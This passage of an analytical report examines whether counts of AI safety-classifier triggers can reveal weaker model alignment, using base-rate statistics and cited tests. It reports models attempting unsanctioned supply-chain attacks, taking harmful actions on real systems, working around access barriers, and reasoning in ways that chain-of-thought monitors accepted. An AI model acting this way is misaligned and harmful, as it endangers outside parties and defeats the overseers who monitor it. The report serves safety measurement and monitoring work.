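A false-positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations. Self-assessment can still be used at that rate because, like the probe, it doesn't interrupt users when it fires.

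The flag concerns the request, so Claude can refuse and still flag the conversation. If an updated model starts answering harmful requests that its predecessor refused, the number of flags may stay the same. The change would appear in the record of refusals, so that record is useful for finding the cause of a rise. But the record is the model's own account of what it did, so a developer would have to check a sample of conversations to know how far to trust it.

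The number of flags can also change because the new model is a better judge. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic report that assessments improve as models become more capable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives figures for four models of different sizes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. If an update raised the share of violations caught from 78% to 85%, this better detection would increase the number of true flags by 9% on the same conversations.

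When a safeguard relies on the model to assess its own conversations, weaker alignment could lead to fewer triggers, because a model that becomes worse at refusing harmful requests could also become worse at assessing them. A jailbreak that leads the model to treat a harmful request as legitimate may also lead it to record the conversation as harmless. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get round the safeguards.

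One advantage of counting self-assessment flags is that attackers can't see them, so the flags don't prompt attackers to retry. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages it caught and try variations. Flag counts can still reflect a change in users. The same report mentions a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations, which could easily hide the effect of a model update.

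### Which counts can move

The table assumes that users send the same new messages and that the developer leaves the safeguard's settings alone. Only the model changes.

| Safeguard | What it reads | Can its count move? |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier, single exchange | The user's request | No |
| Input classifier, long conversation or agent work | The latest request, the model's earlier answers and the results of its actions | Yes, after the model's first answer |
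| Output classifier | The model's answer | Yes |
| Exchange classifier | The request, then the answer together with the request | Yes, except for triggers on an opening request before the model answers |
| Probe | The model's activations | Yes, even if the wording of the answer stays the same |
| Second stage of *Constitutional Classifiers++* | The request and the answer so far, combined with the probe's score | Yes |
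| Self-assessment | The whole conversation, including any refusal | Yes, mainly because the new model may judge the same conversation differently |

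## Can the trigger count alone show which cause is at work?

The trigger count alone usually can't show which cause is at work. Weaker alignment, a rise in attempts and a classifier that misfires slightly more often can each raise the total by the same 9%. The total can also fall while the model's alignment weakens. A short calculation shows why, and identifies the few cases in which the count does narrow down the cause.

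### The expected number of triggers

Take an output classifier that checks each exchange once. The expected number of triggers, T, is the sum of its true and false triggers:

T = N[q·m·s + (1 − q·m)·f]

Here N is the number of exchanges, q the share of them that are attempts, m the model's pass-through rate, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. A share qm of exchanges end in a harmful answer, and the classifier catches a share s of those. The rest end in a harmless answer, and the classifier fires on a share f of them. The formula leaves out harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, which matters more in agent work than in chat.

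In an invented example, a product handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 5,000 of them (0.05%) are attempts to get a harmful answer. The model gives a harmful answer to 500 of these attempts (10%), and the classifier catches 450 of those answers (90%). The classifier also fires on 0.045% of the harmless answers, which adds about 4,500 false triggers and brings the day's total to about 4,950.

That total is realistic, since its share of all exchanges is close to the refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but the share of attempts is a guess. For comparison, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

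The table shows what happens if one thing changes overnight.

| What changes | True triggers | False triggers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 450 | 4,500 | 4,950 |
| The model gives harmful answers to 20% of attempts instead of 10% | 900 | 4,500 | 5,400 |
| Users make 10,000 attempts instead of 5,000 | 900 | 4,500 | 5,400 |
| The false-positive rate rises by a tenth, from 0.045% to 0.0495% | 450 | 4,950 | 5,400 |

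Each change adds about 450 triggers, a rise of 9%. Doubling the pass-through rate and doubling the attempts give exactly the same total, because q and m appear in the formula only as a product. Raising the false-positive rate gives a total less than one trigger away from that. A 9% increase in traffic would have the same effect, but the developer knows the number of exchanges and can correct for it.

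A classifier's false-positive rate can rise even if the classifier hasn't changed, because the rate is an average over all harmless answers and depends on what they contain. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several classifiers that look for AI agents under an attacker's control fired more often on harmless activity that resembled an attack than on ordinary harmless activity. The share of alerts that were true therefore depended as much on the mix of harmless activity as on how common attacks were.

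### Why a doubling barely shows

Harmful answers doubled in two rows of the table, yet the total trigger count rose by only 9%, because only 9% of the original triggers were true. If nothing else changes, the percentage rise in the total equals the percentage rise in harmful answers multiplied by the share of original triggers that were true. A smaller weakening would be hard to notice. If the pass-through rate rose from 10% to 11%, the total would rise by 45 triggers, or less than 1%.

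The false-positive rate affects the trigger count much more than sensitivity does, because it applies to almost 10 million answers and sensitivity applies to only 500. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows the same imbalance in simulated disease tests. When a disease was very rare, the gap between the share of people who tested positive and the share who were ill depended mainly on how often healthy people tested positive. In the invented example, raising sensitivity to 100% would add only 50 triggers, so a more sensitive classifier can explain a 9% rise only if it also flags more harmless answers.

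Ten false triggers for every true one is a good result for events this rare. One of the detectors of hijacked agents produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the activity. Harmful answers in the invented example are 400 times rarer than those attacks.

Real differences between classifiers can be far larger than a tenth. Anthropic set the thresholds of two of its systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that on Anthropic's production traffic, the older system, which had separate input and output classifiers, had a refusal rate of 0.073%, while the exchange classifier had a rate of 0.038%. A developer who replaced the older system with the exchange classifier could see its trigger count fall by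 almost half with the same model and users.

### Classifiers with very few false triggers

The trigger count is much more informative when false triggers are rare. The next table shows how doubling harmful answers from 500 to 1,000 affects the count at different false-positive rates, with sensitivity still at 90%.

| False-positive rate | False triggers | Total before | Total after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
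| 1% | 100,000 | 100,450 | 100,900 | 0.4% |
| 0.045% | 4,500 | 4,950 | 5,400 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 550 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 460 | 910 | 98% |

If the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.001%, a developer who sees 450 extra triggers can be fairly confident that most of them are true positives. For all 450 to be false, the false-positive rate would have to rise to five and a half times that level.

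In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached a similar figure for a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector recognised every trace, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

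Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is 50 times one in 100,000, although an unknown number of those refusals were true triggers. A plant's safety system comes much closer to the ideal. All five trips of the refinery heater were responses to real demands, so nobody had to pick them out from thousands of false trips.

Even if the classifier had no false triggers, a higher count could mean either that the model's alignment has weakened or that attempts to misuse it have increased.

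### Working backwards from the count

Could the developer subtract the false triggers and calculate the number of harmful answers? Epidemiologists do something similar when they estimate how many people have had a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, use the same formula as above, with the share of infected people in place of q·m. Solved for the share of harmful answers, it becomes:

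share of harmful answers = (T/N − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. For the ordinary day in the invented example, the estimator gives (0.0495% − 0.045%) / (90% − 0.045%), or about 0.005%, which matches the true figure of 500 harmful answers in 10 million.

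The result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the developer used a rate of 0.0495%, a tenth above the true value, the formula would give zero harmful answers, and any higher rate would give a negative number.

A COVID-19 study had this problem in April 2020. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of their sample, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of known cases. In earlier trials, the test had given two positives in 401 samples known to be negative, which suggests a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

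But if the test's false-positive rate were 1.5%, all 50 positive results could be false, and the test would still give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time. Allowing for this uncertainty, Gelman and Carpenter found that the data fitted any infection rate from zero to about 2%. They point out that the number of positive results alone can't determine the infection rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

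An AI developer has one more unknown, because the share of harmful answers is the share of attempts multiplied by the pass-through rate. It also has a much smaller false-positive rate to measure. To estimate a rate of 0.045% with a standard error one-tenth that size, the developer would need about 100 false triggers, and so would have to run the classifier on about 220,000 answers known to be harmless. The developer would then know the number of harmful answers only very roughly, and would still have to find out how many attempts there had been.

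### Could the rise be noise?

The daily trigger count varies even when the model, the users and the classifier stay the same. If triggers occur independently, the standard error of a daily count, a measure of its random variation, is about the square root of the count, or about 70 for 4,950 triggers. Both days' counts vary randomly, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(4,950 + 5,400), or about 102. The rise of 450 is 4.4 times that. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, up or down, in only about one in 100,000 pairs of days.

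Triggers often aren't independent, because one determined person can set off a classifier hundreds of times in an afternoon. Zhao and colleagues found that many people who tried to jailbreak the team's chatbots pasted in prompts circulating online. Only 211 users sent one such prompt 3,903 times, an average of more than 18 times each, and 88 users sent a second prompt 883 times.

Use of a commercial product can be even more uneven. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate for a Claude Fable 5 safeguard that limits help with developing competing models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If a few of those organizations finished a project, the number of affected exchanges could drop noticeably.

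The design effect measures how much this kind of clustering increases the variance, which is the square of the standard error. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of observations in a cluster, and ρ measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning identical. If triggers always came in batches of 25 from the same account, ρ would be 1 and the variance would be 25 times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that, in AI tests, a perfectly correlated cluster counts as a single observation. The 4,950 triggers would then count as only 198 independent ones.

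A handful of very active accounts can have the same effect. Suppose 4,350 accounts each trigger the classifier once in a day and three others each trigger it 200 times. If the number of very active accounts varies randomly from day to day, the variance of the daily total is again about 25 times as large as it would be if triggers were independent. If five such accounts were active the next day instead of three, the total would rise by 400.

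When the variance is 25 times as large, the standard error is five times as large, or about 509, so the rise of 450 is only 0.9 standard errors. Even without any lasting change, more than a third of pairs of days would differ by at least that much.

The developer can find out how much its count normally varies by looking at the weeks before the update. It can also compare the average of the 14 days before the update with the average of the 14 days after it, which would reduce the standard error from 509 to about 136 if the very active accounts come and go independently from one day to the next. A lasting rise of 450 a day would then be 3.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but the developer still wouldn't know what had caused it.

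### A falling count with a weaker model

Now suppose the developer releases a new model together with a better classifier. The new model gives harmful answers to 20% of attempts instead of 10%, and the new classifier produces 85% fewer false triggers. True triggers rise from 450 to 900, while false triggers fall from 4,500 to 675. The total drops by 68%, from 4,950 to about 1,575.

The model would be giving twice as many harmful answers as before, and twice as many would get past the classifier. But users would notice far fewer interruptions, and the developer might well report the update as a success. With the new classifier, the pass-through rate could rise to 95% before the total returned to 4,950.

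When Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5, fallbacks fell by about as much in testing. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use biology. It had also announced the change, so nobody had reason to attribute the drop to the model.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced a new model along with new cybersecurity safeguards that block 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that let users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop exploits for them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These figures don't suggest that Fable 5.1 is less aligned than its predecessor, but a drop that large could easily hide a change in the model's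 alignment in either direction.

An improvement much smaller than 85% can hide a weaker model. If the false-positive rate falls by a tenth as the pass-through rate doubles, the 450 additional true triggers offset the 450 fewer false ones, and the total stays at 4,950.

The count can also fall because the classifier has become worse at recognising harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked automated transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is no evidence of how common failures are. If the classifier's sensitivity in the invented example fell from 90% to 20%, 1,000 harmful answers would produce only 200 true triggers, fewer than the 450 that 500 harmful answers produced before.

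### What the count does to the odds

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say exactly how much evidence the count provides. For two competing explanations, A and B:

odds of A against B after seeing the count = odds before × (probability of the count if A is true / probability of the count if B is true)

The developer should expect about 5,400 triggers whether the pass-through rate has doubled or the false-positive rate has risen by a tenth. If the random variation is also similar, that count is equally likely under either cause, so seeing it doesn't change their relative odds. A developer who thought a higher false-positive rate was three times as likely as a weaker model before looking at the log should still think so afterwards. The count also can't distinguish a doubling of attempts from a weaker model.

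The count does affect the odds that anything has changed at all. If triggers are independent, the observed rise is roughly 18,000 times as probable with a 450 increase in the expected daily total as with an unchanged one. If clustering makes the variance 25 times as large, the rise is only about 1.5 times as probable, which is hardly any evidence of a change.

A developer may still have good reasons to favour one explanation. For the total to rise by 9%, either the model has to give in twice as often or the false-positive rate has to rise by only a tenth. If past updates often shifted the false-positive rate by that much and seldom doubled the pass-through rate, a higher false-positive rate is the better guess. But that judgement comes from records of past updates. The new total doesn't change the odds, because both explanations predict the same total. To change them, the developer needs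 a measurement for which the explanations predict different results, such as the pass-through rate on a fixed set of attempts.

Very large rises are an exception. In the invented example, users make 5,000 attempts a day, so a model that complied with all of them would cause only 4,500 true triggers. That would bring the total to about 9,000, or 82% above normal. If the count doubled, the developer could conclude that a weaker model was not the only cause.

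Real data can leave the same ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers for toxic language over the conversations they collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, and the researchers attribute this mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June. A change in users probably does not explain the whole drop, because chatbot replies were toxic more often than user messages in April and May, and less often afterwards.

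However, the researchers had also suspended their GPT-4 chatbot from July to October to save money, leaving only the GPT-3.5 one. If GPT-4 had been giving more of the toxic replies, suspending it would also have lowered their share. The share kept falling after GPT-4 returned, so the update is the more likely cause, but either could explain the drop in the summer of 2023.

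## Which changes in a model raise triggers, and which are weaker alignment?

A model update can raise classifier triggers in at least six ways, and in two of them the model's alignment has clearly weakened. The model may comply with attempts at misuse that it used to refuse, or it may overstep its instructions without being asked to. OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra around the same two dangers, malicious use and unauthorised action by the model.

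The other four changes can raise the count by just as much. The table assumes a classifier that reads the model's answers and actions.

| Change in the model | What reaches the classifier | Weaker alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| It complies with attempts it used to refuse | More harmful answers | Yes |
| It oversteps its instructions unasked | Harmful actions with no attempt behind them | Yes |
| It gives fuller or partial answers where it used to refuse outright | More text on sensitive topics | Depends on what the answers contain |
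| It knows more | Answers that used to be too poor to do harm | Its willingness to help is unchanged, but more harm gets past it |
| It writes more or takes more actions per session | More material to check | No, if the rate per action is steady |
| Its developer has moved refusals to the classifier | Harmful answers that the model used to withhold | Disputed |

### Complying with more attempts

Early tests of GPT-6.2 showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted the model in response. Without that adjustment, the same jailbreak attempts would probably have produced more harmful answers for the classifiers to catch.

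Developers can check for weaker alignment directly by testing the model with its classifiers switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on a set of difficult requests tested this way.

Even a direct test can favor the newer model. The card includes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those earlier models to score lower for that reason. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on a tenth of all attacks, but not the same ones. If a tester collects only attacks that beat the old model, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on about a tenth.

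OpenAI also used attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. This avoids much of the problem, because each model faces attacks fitted to it. Astra still did better than earlier models. A model passes only if it withholds harmful help on every one of a set number of attempts, so a developer who looked only at the refusal rate could miss a large drop in the chance of passing. If attempts are independent, a model that refuses 99% of them will pass a test of 100 attempts about 37% of the time, and one that refuses 98% will pass about 13% of the time.

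Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked five models, including three versions of Claude, to screen 200 biological sequences for hazards. Half were safe stand-ins for toxins and half were benign. They recorded refusals separately from missing calls, technical failures and scored answers, and found that whether the models engaged depended heavily on the type of sequence.

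Those four categories don't separate a refusal by the model from a block by the provider's external filter. The task was also defensive, so a model that declined it was less useful but not necessarily better aligned. The model versions behind the companies' services changed between the two rounds of testing, and some verdicts changed too. A developer can avoid the first and last of these problems by switching off its own classifiers and keeping both versions of its model.

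### Overstepping without being asked

A model that oversteps on its own is the closest counterpart to a failing plant controller. Nobody has tried to make it misbehave, so a rise in attempts can't explain the demands. For a product that includes agents, the number of demands is:

demands = attempts × pass-through rate + actions × overstepping rate

If agents take two million actions a day and seriously overstep in one of every 20,000, they add 100 demands a day to those from misuse.

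The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra for this kind of behaviour before its release, with the model's cyber classifiers off, and announced the results on 28 September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testers gave models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks in scope, and the internet was not among them. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could contact, so nothing real was at risk.

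The testers measured how often a model tried to reach its target by slipping malicious code into open-source software that outsiders maintained. Astra tried to deliver the code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 did so in none, but it faced fewer scenarios. The headline doesn't fit these runs well, because their instructions listed what was in scope without expressly ruling out everything else.

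In a follow-up, AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most often in early testing and added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs in which Astra acted against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A customer who rewrites an agent's instructions could therefore change the number of demands considerably while the model stays the same.

OpenAI's own tests, also run without production safeguards, suggest the opposite. Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra never tried to cheat in the hacking exercises described earlier. When the models ran into a barrier such as an access error during simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

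Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. AISI's figures also depend on the model's skill as well as its willingness. Runs often ended early because the model couldn't complete a step such as opening a fake account, so a more capable model would reach the final stage more often even if it were no more willing to start. Skill probably doesn't fully explain Astra's higher rates, since Souly and colleagues report them across a range of unsanctioned actions.

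AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier AISI figure of 60 runs out of 499, or 12%. AISI made the simulation more realistic after its early tests, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison between models in the same test is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

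OpenAI's Codex simulation is better evidence about ordinary programming work than any of these hacking exercises. In it, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Random variation in counts this small would typically change the difference by about 10, so a gap of 39 is unlikely to be luck.

The update to Astra halved the number of serious flags, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common. A classifier that looked only for credential searches would therefore have fired more often after the update. Even when every trigger reflects real overstepping, a rise in one classifier's count doesn't show that the model oversteps more overall.

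Anthropic compared several of its models after four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In a simulation of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each did so roughly 30% of the time. If a company had updated from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, a reliable classifier would have fired less often on such tasks.

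Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Such reasoning can also stop a monitor from triggering. Anthropic ran the transcripts of the three main incidents through its current safeguards and found that the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But some newer monitors that read the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

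In a plant, this would be like a single fault that both raises the pressure and disables the shutdown system. A developer who relied on those monitors might see no increase in triggers even if the new model overstepped far more often than its predecessor.

### Fuller and partial answers

A model can also become less likely to refuse outright. OpenAI scores its models on safe completion, which requires that a response contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A model can meet this standard by refusing or by answering only the harmless part of a question.

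A model becomes more useful when it refuses fewer harmless requests, and this can raise the trigger count without any harm. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Suppose an updated model answers 100,000 harmless questions a day on sensitive topics that the old model refused. If the classifier fires on 0.45% of those answers, ten times its average rate on harmless material in the earlier example, it will fire 450 more times a day, raising the total by 9%.

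However, a partial answer can still help someone do harm. A person who wants a prohibited procedure can ask for it in pieces that each look harmless, and Ali and colleagues argue that no screen that checks one item at a time can catch this. A model that refused to discuss the subject at all provided none of these pieces.

Telling which of these has happened requires assessing what the answers contain, because a count of refusals isn't enough. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests, a response scores worse if it could meaningfully help with a harmful request. If an updated model gives longer answers to the same attempts and this score stays level, the extra triggers are not a sign of weaker alignment. If the score gets worse, the model's own alignment has weakened, even if the model refuses as often as before.

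### A model that knows more

An AI model can try to help an attacker and fail because it doesn't know enough. The pass-through rate therefore has two components:

pass-through rate = share of attempts the model tries to help with × share of those answers good enough to do harm

Suppose the old model tries to help with 1,000 of the day's 5,000 attempts, but half of its answers are too vague or wrong to be harmful. That leaves 500 harmful answers. The new model tries to help with the same 1,000 and gets them all right. The pass-through rate rises from 10% to 20%, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity fires 450 more times, although the model refuses as often as before.

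Recent models have improved enough at hacking for this to matter. AISI built a well-defended simulated company network, Zero Energy, and asked models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

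*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found that the new model was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking real, current software. The improvement held across easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category.

Whether the trigger count rises depends on the classifier's rules. A classifier that fires on any attempt to help with an attack would also have flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's failed efforts, so its count would not change. If the classifier fires only on attacks that would work, it would have flagged little from GPT-5.6 Sol on a network like Zero Energy and a great deal from Astra.

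Calling this weaker alignment without qualification would be misleading, because the model is no more willing to help than before. But the developer can't dismiss the rise, because the same training now prevents less harm. A more capable model has to refuse more reliably to stay as safe. To keep the number of harmful answers at 500, a model whose help always works can comply with only 10% of the 5,000 attempts, while its less capable predecessor could comply with 20%.

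### Longer sessions

An agent that works for hours gives a classifier many more chances to fire than a chatbot that answers one question. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. If a classifier makes n independent checks in a session and fires wrongly on a share f of them, the probability of at least one false trigger is:

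1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 0.05% per check, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 0.5% in a session with 10 checks and about 39% in one with 1,000. A developer who counts the sessions in which the classifier fired could see a large increase just because customers have started giving the new model longer jobs.

A newer model may also finish the same job faster, which can lower the number of triggers per task even if its alignment hasn't changed. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as its successor's.

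One failure in a long session can also cause many true triggers. In July 2026, during an AISI test with live internet access, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI explains that AISI had enabled the access so that agents could download tools, and had disabled the model's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying capability. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent that kept up a single line of activity.

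Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for two in 35, so Mythos 5 had about seven times as many per run. But most of Mythos 5's actions came from one agent, so the comparison depends on very few independent failures and is weak evidence of how the two models differ in general.

Developers can account for session length by dividing the number of triggers by the number of checks or actions. If the rate of true triggers per action stays the same, and the classifier and the tasks haven't changed, the extra triggers aren't evidence that the model has become more likely to overstep in any given action. The risk per session has still risen, because an agent that takes ten times as many actions has ten times as many chances to do damage.

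### Refusals moved to the classifier

Some developers use a classifier to block requests that the model itself could refuse. For example, Anthropic's first biology safeguard for Claude Fable 5 blocked almost every biology query. Those triggers resulted from how Anthropic designed the safeguard, so they weren't evidence about the model's alignment.

A developer could train its next model to refuse less, on the assumption that a classifier will catch the harmful answers. The number of true triggers would then rise by design.

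Developers have good reasons to do this. A classifier is quick to update, and it lets them apply different rules to different customers. For example, they can let a vetted laboratory ask questions that an anonymous user can't, whereas a model trained to refuse such questions would normally refuse the laboratory too. The advantage of applying different rules may be shrinking, because OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. That moves some refusals back into the model, so an output classifier should have less to catch from those users.

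The main argument against moving refusals from the model to the classifier is that the classifier then has to be much better. If the model goes from answering 10% of 5,000 attempts to answering 90%, harmful answers rise from 500 to 4,500. A classifier that catches 90% of them would miss 450 instead of 50. To keep misses at 50, it would have to catch almost 99%.

Models also sometimes run without classifiers. In all four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models lacked the cyber safeguards included in its released products, which is standard practice in tests of hacking ability. Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped the three main incidents, which supports having a strong outer layer. But the incidents also show what a model can do when its developer has left the classifiers off, and Anthropic concludes that Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers fail. After seeing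 how Astra behaved without its classifiers, Souly and colleagues emphasize the outer layer more and call sandboxing and monitoring increasingly critical.

Under the definition used here, a model that its developer has deliberately trained to refuse less has a weaker inner layer, because it gives harmful answers more often to the same attempts. The whole product may still be as safe as before if the classifier has improved enough to compensate.

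The trigger log looks the same whether the developer weakened the model's refusals on purpose or by accident, but a developer who did it on purpose can forecast the increase. If the developer expected 450 more true triggers a day and finds 900 more, it still has to explain the other 450.

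## How can a change in users raise triggers?

A change in users can raise triggers in two ways. More people may attempt misuse, so the classifier has more harmful answers to catch. The mix of harmless users may also change. If a new model is better at chemistry or computer security, more chemists and security engineers will use it, and a classifier is more likely to wrongly flag their work than everyday requests. In both cases, the model can be as well aligned as before.

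### More people attempting misuse

A few determined people can make many attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours when testing Anthropic's cascade of classifiers, or about 114 an hour. At this rate, six people working an eight-hour day would make about 5,500 attempts. That would more than double the attempts in the invented example, which has 5,000 attempts and 4,950 triggers a day. If the model also gave a harmful answer to a tenth of these new attempts, triggers would rise by about 10%.

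A new release gives researchers and hobbyists a reason to check whether their old jailbreaks still work. It may also prompt people the developer has banned to try again under new names.

The developer's own staff can also account for much of what a classifier finds. The Next Web reports that of 1,197 high-risk transcripts from the contractor platform where Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. The remaining 62 showed no clearly concerning misuse. The public doesn't use that platform, so the proportions will be different in a commercial product. But a developer that runs many tests just before or after an update should check that its trigger count excludes them.

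Real attackers increasingly automate their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI carried out or coordinated most of them. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers of a software company in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. If a classifier fired on even part of such an operation, the daily number of triggers could jump for two days and then drop back.

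The user can also change while the account stays the same. Attackers in the same group of cases stole AI API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model. One used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To a developer that identifies users by their keys, a long-standing customer would suddenly seem malicious.

A single customer can account for a large amount of misuse, as did the one whose 100,000 violations came to light through self-assessment. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, the cases related to child sexual abuse, the system detected them all in August 2026, and Anthropic reported them to law enforcement. That is an average of more than 3,200 cases a day. In the invented example, one such customer would raise the trigger count by 65%, seven times the rise the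 developer is trying to explain. The customer may have been a business with many users, so the cases do not necessarily come from one person.

These reports show that concentrated misuse happens, but not what share of triggers it usually causes. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its threat report, so they aren't typical of misuse. Anthropic (2025) also says its threat intelligence work is meant to catch harms that its standard detection missed. Some of the worst offenders may therefore have caused few triggers or none.

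The 2026 cases also give some reason to doubt that attackers always switch quickly to the newest model. With one exception, they involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic says the safeguards on those two classes greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, so attackers may have found the other models easier to use. But Fable 5 only came out in June, so there were less than three months for cases to appear.

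The exception was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. Fable 5's classifiers also cover distillation, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Distillation usually takes many requests, so a single campaign could trigger the classifiers many times without anyone asking about a weapon.

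More attempts at misuse don't always produce more triggers, because attackers can split an operation into requests that each look harmless. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that checks for patterns across requests for this reason. Anthropic opened it to customers in November 2026. A developer who counts only triggers on single exchanges could miss a large rise in this kind of misuse.

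### Harmless users with riskier-looking work

A classifier's false-positive rate can differ widely between harmless topics. In the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic tested classifiers for chemical weapons on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which has much harder questions written by specialists. The researchers suggest that telling harmless from harmful chemistry at this level may take more expertise than the classifiers had.

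If 1% of a product's traffic moved from the easier kind of question to the harder kind, the overall trigger rate would rise by

0.01 × (26.05% − 1.50%) ≈ 0.25 percentage points

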